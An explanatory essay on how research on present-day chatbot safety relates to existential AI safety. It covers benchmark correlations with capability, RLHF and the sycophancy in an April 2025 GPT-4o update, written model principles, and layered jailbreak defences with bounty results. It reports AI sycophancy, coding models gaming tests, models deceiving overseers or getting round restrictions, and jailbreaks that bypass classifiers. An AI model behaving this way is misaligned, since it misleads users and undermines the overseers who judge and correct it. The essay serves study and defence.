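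Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that he can treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. Critch's view seems right for products like passenger aircraft, which have to meet a fixed standard before anyone may fly them. It's less convincing for chatbots, which still made frequent mistakes when companies released them.

Another commenter, Nisan, pointed out that commercial pressure may stop too early. He would accept Critch's view if any product that passed a company's internal review and didn't immediately provoke lawsuits were also aligned well enough not to end the world, but he doubts that it would be. This seems to me the main weakness of the neglect test. Thousands of people can work on a problem without addressing the dangerous part, because customers are satisfied long before that part is solved.

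The same test matters to donors. Some critics argue that much of the money given for existential safety pays for product safety. Donors start from the risk of extinction, conclude that alignment is the most important problem, and fund work on aligning current models because those are available. The researchers they fund evaluate, attack and monitor chatbots, much as a company's own safety team would. Companies have to do this work before they can sell the product, and some already pay outside specialists for it. If charities that were worried about dangerous self-driving cars paid to make today's cars safer, the work would be valuable, but it would also put more self-driving cars on the road. Safer chatbots likewise bring in more customers, whose money helps build more capable models.

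The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the donor. If the company would have paid for the same work, the donor has mostly saved it some money. But a company has much less reason to pay for a test that might delay its next release, and a tester who relies on that company for income has a reason to go easy on it. The argument also concerns only who should pay, since a finding about how models fail is just as useful if a company funded it.

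### Indirect value

Interpretability and accountability get Critch's highest scores largely because of their possible political effects. He uses the term *governance demand* for social and political pressure on companies to make their technology have, or avoid, some large effect on society. Examples include "AI should be fair" and "AI should not cause human extinction." Companies can resist a demand by saying that it's technically impossible, but that excuse becomes harder to use once researchers publish a method that works or one company adopts it. A company will also find it harder to call a demand unreasonable if the necessary method is one year of research away than if it is ten years away. Critch thinks weakening this excuse is the most important contribution computer scientists can make to existential safety.

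Critch hoped that interpretability would help institutions cooperate by letting them see how each other's AI systems work. He argued for accountability by comparing AI with the drug industry, where most companies may not make synthetic viruses at all, and those with permission must follow set procedures and allow outside inspections. When he was writing in 2020, a technology company could build a potentially dangerous AI system in a private laboratory with almost no such rules. He hoped that people who got used to asking whether a program's decisions were accountable would start to ask the same about the company that made it.

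Hendrycks and Mazeika give further reasons to value indirect effects. They cite a report for the American defence department which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The internet still has security problems because its early designs ignored security. Governments also tend to act in a crisis, using whatever ideas are available, so a safety method that already works is more likely to become law than one that researchers still have to invent.

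Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, used Critch's reasoning to defend the two areas at the bottom of Critch's table. Most governance demands require companies to give their systems some vaguely defined property, such as fairness. To meet one, developers have to work out which behaviour has that property and train the system towards it, using methods very close to preference learning. They then have to make sure that the system keeps the property in new situations, which is a matter of robustness. Shah expected these methods to ensure within a decade that language systems almost never deceived people into thinking they were human. I find this argument persuasive, but Critch could still answer that he scored each area by its most likely use, and that companies will use preference learning mainly to sell things.

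Koen Holtman questioned whether missing technology is what holds up regulation. He had worked for a medical equipment company, where regulators required records of every step in development and testing and could keep a product off the market. Governments could require the same of AI companies without any new research. Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless, as when an established company helps write rules that keep out its competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but he thought even imperfect rules, like the European Union's data protection law, are valuable because they establish that governments may set limits at all.

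Indirect value is also the easiest test to pass, since almost any paper might influence a standard someday. The commenter William_S asked for examples of future demands that would have to wait for research. That seems the right question for anyone who relies on this test. If they can name the demand and the missing method, others can at least check whether the method would be enough.

### Differential progress

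A model can score better on a safety measure because it has become safer or only because it has become more capable. If the score rises while the model's general abilities stay the same, the change is clearly good for safety. If its abilities also rise, the total risk may not have fallen, because a more capable model can do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to measure both safety and general abilities, and to look for methods that improve safety more than ordinary progress would.

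Some leaders of AI companies reply that safety research needs the most capable models. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, has called discussing safety and capabilities separately a false dichotomy. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* tested whether safety research needs such models on 477 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using a language model to judge how far each main result depended on advanced models. Only 2.7 per cent needed the most capable models of their day. Stronger models helped with another 32.9 per cent, and the other 64.4 per cent did not need them. Even among the most cited quarter, only 7.3 per cent needed the most capable models.

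This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's view that safety researchers can leave capabilities to everyone else, but it covers only research people have managed to do. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger models, nobody can publish experiments on it until those models exist.

### Measuring safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of differential progress into a measurement. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They used three steps to find out which benchmarks, or standard tests, allow this.

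1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test wouldn't count for more just because its scores were more spread out.
2. They used a method called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capability score. It captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the test results.
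3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their score on a safety benchmark, always arranged so that higher meant safer. Then they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Five invented models are enough to show the calculation:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truth quiz | Resistance to attacks |
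|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 54 | −1.59 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −1.24 | 35 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 58 | −0.18 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 66 | 0.88 | 45 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 72 | 2.12 | 70 | 50 |

The maths scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so Model A's rescaled maths score is (20 − 50)/20 = −1.5. The knowledge scores have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, which gives A a rescaled score of −0.75. When there are two tests whose scores rise together, principal component analysis gives each a weight of 1/√2. Model A's capability score is therefore (−1.5 − 0.75)/√2, or −1.59.

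When there are no ties, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truth quiz puts the models in the same order as capability, except that C and D are swapped. Both have d = 1, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could do well on this quiz just by building a more capable model. On resistance to attacks, the models' ranks from A to E are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. That makes Σd² = 26 and ρ = −0.3, so greater capability doesn't bring a better score. Five models are far too few for a real study, though, since leaving out just one can move this second result to anywhere from −0.6 to 0.

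The actual results varied a great deal. These are some of them, rounded:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 0.78 |
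| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge is expected, because a model that knows more biology will also know more dangerous biology.

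These results don't favour either research agenda. Experiments on scalable oversight, a typical concern of existential safety, use the QuALITY and GPQA benchmarks. Judged by those benchmarks, scalable oversight looks like ordinary capability research. Sycophancy is an everyday nuisance for chatbot users, yet it gets worse as models improve.

The conclusion about scalable oversight is too hasty, though. A researcher might use GPQA to test whether people who don't know the answers can still supervise a model that does. A model's accuracy on the questions reveals very little about that. Ren and colleagues show that a high GPQA score isn't evidence of safety, which is a good reason not to advertise it as such, but oversight research that uses GPQA may still be worth doing.

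### Does the measurement hold up?

Later work supports the idea that one number can summarise general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates results on 39 benchmarks well. Safety benchmarks are also heavily correlated with one another, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues that covers eight such benchmarks and 192 models.

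The meaning of a correlation is less certain. In the comments on adamk and colleagues' summary of the study, shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training. The two scores could then rise together even if capability did not improve safety. If developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. adamk conceded that the correlations don't prove causation and may not last, but defended them as a practical starting point.

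Another reader, nostalgebraist, noted that a correlation doesn't measure how much the scores differ. If every model scores between 70 and 72, nobody can advertise a big improvement, even if the more capable models consistently score higher.

The choice of scoring rule can also change the answer. Ren and colleagues compared measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. One common measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and another only 0.20. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Across 20 models, scores on a standard test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with the average success rate on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the success rate on safe records alone.

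Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can be misleading. That figure of 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. With seven models, those that did better on R-Judge's safe records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, a larger sample, so their highest correlations are probably not due to chance, but a value like −0.31 could easily be.

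It is still unclear whether more capable models behave worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, mentions several with early evidence that more capable models behave worse or are easier to attack. Wang and colleagues compared models' capability with how well they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 in a larger group of 40, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between them may not be real.

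Whether one model is safer than another also depends on what "safer" should mean. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. The weaker model will look safer on a benchmark that measures dangerous knowledge, but usually less safe on one that measures mistakes. People cannot use a correlation to decide which of these they ought to care about.

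### False statements by chatbots

Nearly everyone in mainstream LLM safety wants chatbots to stop making false statements. Whether a false statement bears on existential safety depends partly on why it is false. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training data has the wrong year is inaccurate. If it also expresses certainty, it is badly calibrated. It is dishonest only if it states something that, in some sense, it holds to be false.

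Judged by severity, honesty matters most. In a series of posts on practical safety research, Hendrycks worries about a model that deceives people about its plans until they can no longer correct it. An ordinary factual mistake could contribute to catastrophe only much less directly, such as by gradually eroding public knowledge.

The transfer test also separates factual mistakes from dishonesty. More capable models tend to know more, as the TruthfulQA results suggest, so many factual mistakes should disappear without special effort. Hendrycks sees little evidence that honesty improves similarly, and a more capable model might be better at lying. But he also reports that critics call current tools for detecting dishonesty fragile and say researchers often goad models into lying. Dishonesty may well remain a problem in stronger systems where current solutions no longer work.

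Companies have a strong incentive to reduce factual mistakes because customers complain about them, so accuracy is not a neglected problem. But a company might tolerate small dishonesties that please its users. Hendrycks gave honesty his highest rating for neglect, though he expected it to become less neglected soon because machine-learning researchers would easily see its appeal.

Accuracy does badly on differential progress too, because making a model more accurate is much the same as making it more capable. Honesty does better, but Hendrycks notes that a good lie detector might bring out knowledge a model had been hiding, and so make the model more useful.

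Considering indirect value can change the conclusion about whether to fund accuracy research. Suppose a government wants to limit how many errors medical chatbots make, and companies say nobody can measure this. Researchers who develop a reliable measure would be working on a product problem that companies already care about and that better models may largely solve. The neglect and differential-progress tests therefore imply that a donor worried about extinction should spend the money elsewhere. By Critch's reasoning, the same donor might fund the work, because a regulator that has learned to check a company's claims about medical errors will be better prepared to check its claims about loss of control.

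## Training models on human preferences

Critch gave preference learning some of the lowest scores in his table, both for helpfulness to existential safety and for neglect. Its best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Researchers interested in long-run alignment got it working on video games and simulated robots in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI described using it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and RLHF soon became the standard way to make a chatbot usable. People who fear extinction still disagree about whether RLHF's wide adoption was a good thing.

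### How the method works

Developers usually start by fine-tuning a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. Then they do three things:

1. They show people several answers to the same prompt and ask which ones they prefer.
2. They train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward.
3. They use reinforcement learning to make the language model give answers with a high reward, and subtract a penalty if it drifts too far from its starting point.

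The reward model predicts a choice between two answers from the gap between their rewards, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who will win:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r_w is the reward of the answer a person chose and r_l the reward of the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the reward model assigns a reward of 2 to a flattering answer and 1 to a candid one. Because the gap is 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose the flattering answer. If the next person chooses it, the loss is 0.31. If they choose the candid answer, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

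The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited sample of answers. Its scores may be meaningless for text unlike anything in that sample, and a language model that chased the reward alone could end up writing such text. For a prompt x and an answer y, the language model therefore maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave that answer at the start, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

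Suppose the starting model gives the candid answer 80 per cent of the time and the flattering one 20 per cent. If β is 1, the best mix contains about 40 per cent flattery. The flattering answer is then worth 2 − log(0.405/0.2) and the candid one 1 − log(0.595/0.8). Both come to 1.30, so shifting further gains nothing. If β is 0.2, the share of flattery rises to 97 per cent, and with no penalty it reaches 100. Strong optimisation can therefore make the model flatter nearly every time, even though only 73 per cent of people were assumed to prefer flattery.

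### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). For example, it is hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot may satisfy a crude definition without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers connected this problem to the worry, which they traced to Bostrom and others, that an AI system's objectives might not match people's values.

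Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, far more than people can judge. The reward model therefore provided most of the feedback, and people judged less than 1 per cent of what the systems did.

Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Simulated robots trained on 700 of these comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight standard control tasks as robots trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. Some systems matched or beat ordinary training, while the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which no score existed, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

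"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the game's goal. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this, but that remedy depends on people being able to see that something has gone wrong.

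Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The training data consisted of about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by people, 33,000 prompts for which contractors ranked the model's answers, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which needed no human input. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gave the reward model 36 pairs to learn from.

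Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to imitate. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

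InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes. When the researchers told it to be offensive, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. It also lost some ability on standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well.

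The human preferences came from a small group of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that these were the right people to ask.

### Why optimising approval produces flattery

People approve of answers for reasons other than quality. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward modesty about uncertain matters. The contractors may have rewarded hedging in general, which would have taught the model to hedge even when the answer was clear.

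Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, can arise in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

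OpenAI's explanation closely matches the arithmetic in the business plan example. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small share of users had gone well, as one would expect if users like agreement. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

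A product team can treat this as a bad update with a known cause. Existential-safety researchers tend to see it as a small instance of the outer alignment problem, in which training optimises a proxy, such as approval, instead of what people want. The harder training optimises the proxy, the more any difference between the two matters. Thumbs-up clicks were a proxy for helping users, just as the faulty reward in Pong was a proxy for winning. Coding models have similarly learned to pass tests without solving the problem. A much more capable system would have more ways to raise its score, including deceiving the people who judge it or taking control of how they judge. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) says researchers should most want to study failures in which models mislead or overpower their overseers.

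The GPT-4o episode is good evidence for part of this argument, because a proxy failed in a major product and the developer's checks missed it. It is weak evidence for the rest, because nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to gain influence over anyone. Training had made agreeable answers more common. Users also noticed within days, since excessive praise is easy to spot. Subtly wrong advice on matters they couldn't check would have been much harder to notice. More capable models may not solve the problem by themselves, because Ren and colleagues found that such models tended to be more sycophantic.

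### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down what makes an answer good, so that training depends less on what raters happen to like. In Constitutional AI, an early example from Anthropic, an AI model rather than a person compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a list of principles. These choices then train the reward model. This is cheaper than hiring people, and outsiders can read the principles and dispute them.

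Training on written principles still relies on a proxy. Jessica Dai noted in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, that some of Claude's principles called for the answer that *indicates* or *implies* that the AI has good aims. A model can score well on those by sounding well-intentioned. Better wording would help, but a person or model still has to score answers against the principle, and either can be wrong or fooled.

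OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests for how well models follow it (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI then reorganised the document on 29 October around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

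Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of training on human preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec includes an updated chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The update also drops much of the old style guidance.

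Several passages address the weakness that GPT-4o exposed. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its help. The passage also warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

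Other parts of the Spec come directly from existential safety concerns. Models must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and they should report signs that they or their oversight have gone wrong. Mowshowitz welcomes this but dislikes a change to the Spec's list of risks. The old list separated misaligned goals from execution errors, while the new one puts both under failures that originate with the model. His objection seems right, because better comprehension would help a model that deletes the wrong files after misreading a request, but greater competence would make the problem worse in a model that deletes files to get around a restriction.

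Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Both companies still have to train their models to follow these documents. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would make models absorb the principles. Anthropic tested one such method, training on the reasons for good behaviour, in *Teaching Claude Why*.

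### Did RLHF reduce the risk or speed up the industry?

In his post, Christiano defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Before then, he recalls, most researchers thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail once it worked. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he thought researchers would learn more about such failures from a working system than from arguing about an imaginary one. More ambitious methods also need the same techniques. In *debate*, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, so developers still have to train models on human verdicts.

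Some critics say that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid anything that looks bad. This is the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger warned about. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or give a model weak judges and check their verdicts with stronger ones. He also doubts that companies would look for deeper solutions without RLHF, since they could find other quick fixes. His reply addresses the worry that researchers will miss problems better than the worry that companies will. OpenAI had plenty of ways to look for sycophancy in GPT-4o, but it released the update after seeing good approval figures.

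Most of the dispute is about whether RLHF sped up AI development. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for many people to use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have done about as well.

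OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had apparently not been trained with RLHF and behaved so badly towards users that he called it economically unviable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, because earlier models without RLHF lacked some of its faults. The information about Sydney's training was partly guesswork, so the example is weak evidence either way.

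Habryka and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they began. Habryka's $10 billion was a few per cent of his own broad estimate of yearly AI investment, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates cover the whole product, so the share due to RLHF must be smaller. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at perhaps a few days.

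Dai, who is outside this community, thinks talk of extinction feeds the hype about AI and that companies' alignment research is often "product development in disguise". She remarks that focus groups were the original reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). She doesn't want the research to stop, but she finds it too convenient that the main methods for aligning AI are also so good for making products. Her suspicion is reasonable, though a method can help sell chatbots and also reduce risk. Her stronger point is that RLHF changes how a chatbot sounds but not its underlying abilities, which were the original reason to fear extinction.

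Everyone in this dispute agrees that the problem is severe, since a powerful system that pursues the wrong proxy could do irreversible harm. There is also a fair amount of agreement about how well RLHF will transfer to much stronger systems, because Christiano himself doesn't expect the basic version to be enough for them. They disagree about whether work on RLHF advances safety more than capabilities, and about whether it is neglected.

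People who disagree about whether RLHF is differential progress, meaning that it advances safety more than capabilities, can cite the same figures. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, further spending on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. The low cost will please people who want companies to adopt safety methods, but people who want AI to slow down will see that it also benefits the industry. If "capabilities" means what a model is able to do, RLHF adds little, because it mostly changes which of its existing abilities a model uses. But it makes those abilities much easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. A benchmark can't separate these two effects, and scores based on human preferences rise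 with general capability anyway.

The neglect test depends on who would have developed RLHF if safety researchers hadn't. Christiano is sure that companies would have done so once it mattered commercially. Habryka replied that when ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory with its own version, and its founders came from OpenAI. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have done it anyway, or sped up dangerous AI. Christiano answered that doing something earlier matters, and that one has to weigh the downsides against the benefits.

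That is a fair reply, but the benefit of being early depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work he had hoped for, including debate, didn't work well with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected this work to produce useful results with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent those years on something else.

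The choice is easier for someone deciding what to work on now, because every major developer has a commercial reason to improve RLHF. Christiano doesn't count such improvements as alignment progress unless they address a failure that matters, such as a model giving wrong answers that its human judges can't recognise. Silva and Oduro counted far fewer papers on scalable oversight, which addresses this failure, than on alignment training.

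## Blocking dangerous requests

Developers also use preference training to teach chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Early research on jailbreaks mostly dealt with offensive text or with facts that anyone could find through a search engine. Insults from a chatbot embarrassed its developer but had little to do with human survival. Jailbreaks became more serious as models became capable enough in biology and computer security to help people with attacks they couldn't manage alone. The danger of a jailbreak now depends on how much the model can help an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

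### Layers of defence

Companies that run chatbots on their own servers usually protect them in several layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They add classifiers, separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's answers and block anything that looks dangerous. They also monitor accounts, because someone who asks fifty borderline questions in a month is easier to spot than someone who asks one.

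Extra layers help most when they fail in different ways. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing.

Filters also block legitimate requests. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and a filter catches 95 per cent of these attempts but wrongly blocks 0.38 per cent of other conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would block nine or ten real attempts and about 3,800 harmless conversations, many of them probably with chemistry students. A developer can raise nearly any filter's catch rate by making it refuse more, so the catch rate means little without the rate of false refusals.

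### Thousands of hours of attacks

One of the largest public tests of such a defence comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrated on *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong, so a trick that works only now and then is of limited use. They built their classifiers as follows:

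1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A model without refusal training wrote example questions and answers for each category. Other programs translated and reworded these, and added known types of jailbreak.
3. The researchers trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer. After each token, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once that chance passes a threshold.

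Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. At roughly equal detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

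Sharma and colleagues argue that even an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting each detailed answer would be far from a weapon. If the attacker needs ten answers, the chance of getting them all is about 0.6 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and a real attacker could try again or look up a missing step in a textbook.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was useless as a product. The team then built a cheaper, less strict version for chemical weapons and tested it on automatically generated attacks of kinds not in its training data. This version blocked more than 95 per cent of them, while a model with refusal training alone blocked 14 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7 per cent to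 the cost of running the model.

These results are impressive, but they come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict version, while the usable version was tested only with automated attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of that gap a year later. Further testing had found universal jailbreaks against the earlier design, partly because its output classifier evaluated each answer without the question. The new classifier evaluates both together. To save money, a cheap check screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, this check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. A probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers are, so the two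 layers work well together.

In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts by testers | Extra computing (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
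| Cheap check added | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe as the cheap check | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the new design needs less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it blocks attacks better. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four serious flaws on average, but testers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent, so the new techniques explain little of that improvement.

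Determined experts can still bypass these safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes account monitoring more important, because a company has many chances to notice an attack that needs thousands of attempts.

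### What a model adds

A jailbroken model is dangerous only if it gives an attacker something they lacked. Researchers call this *marginal risk*: the extra risk from a model compared with what people could do without it. In its simplest form:

Marginal risk = n × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here n is the number of people who attempt an attack, p₁ is each person's chance of success with the model, p₀ is their chance without it, and D is the damage from one success. Studies usually report *uplift*, the ratio p₁/p₀. An uplift of 2 is alarming if one attempt in a hundred succeeds without the model, but much less so if one in a billion does. A model might also raise n by making an attack look feasible to people who would never have tried, and this effect is hard to measure in a trial.

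*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the methods. They used a harmless virus in five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

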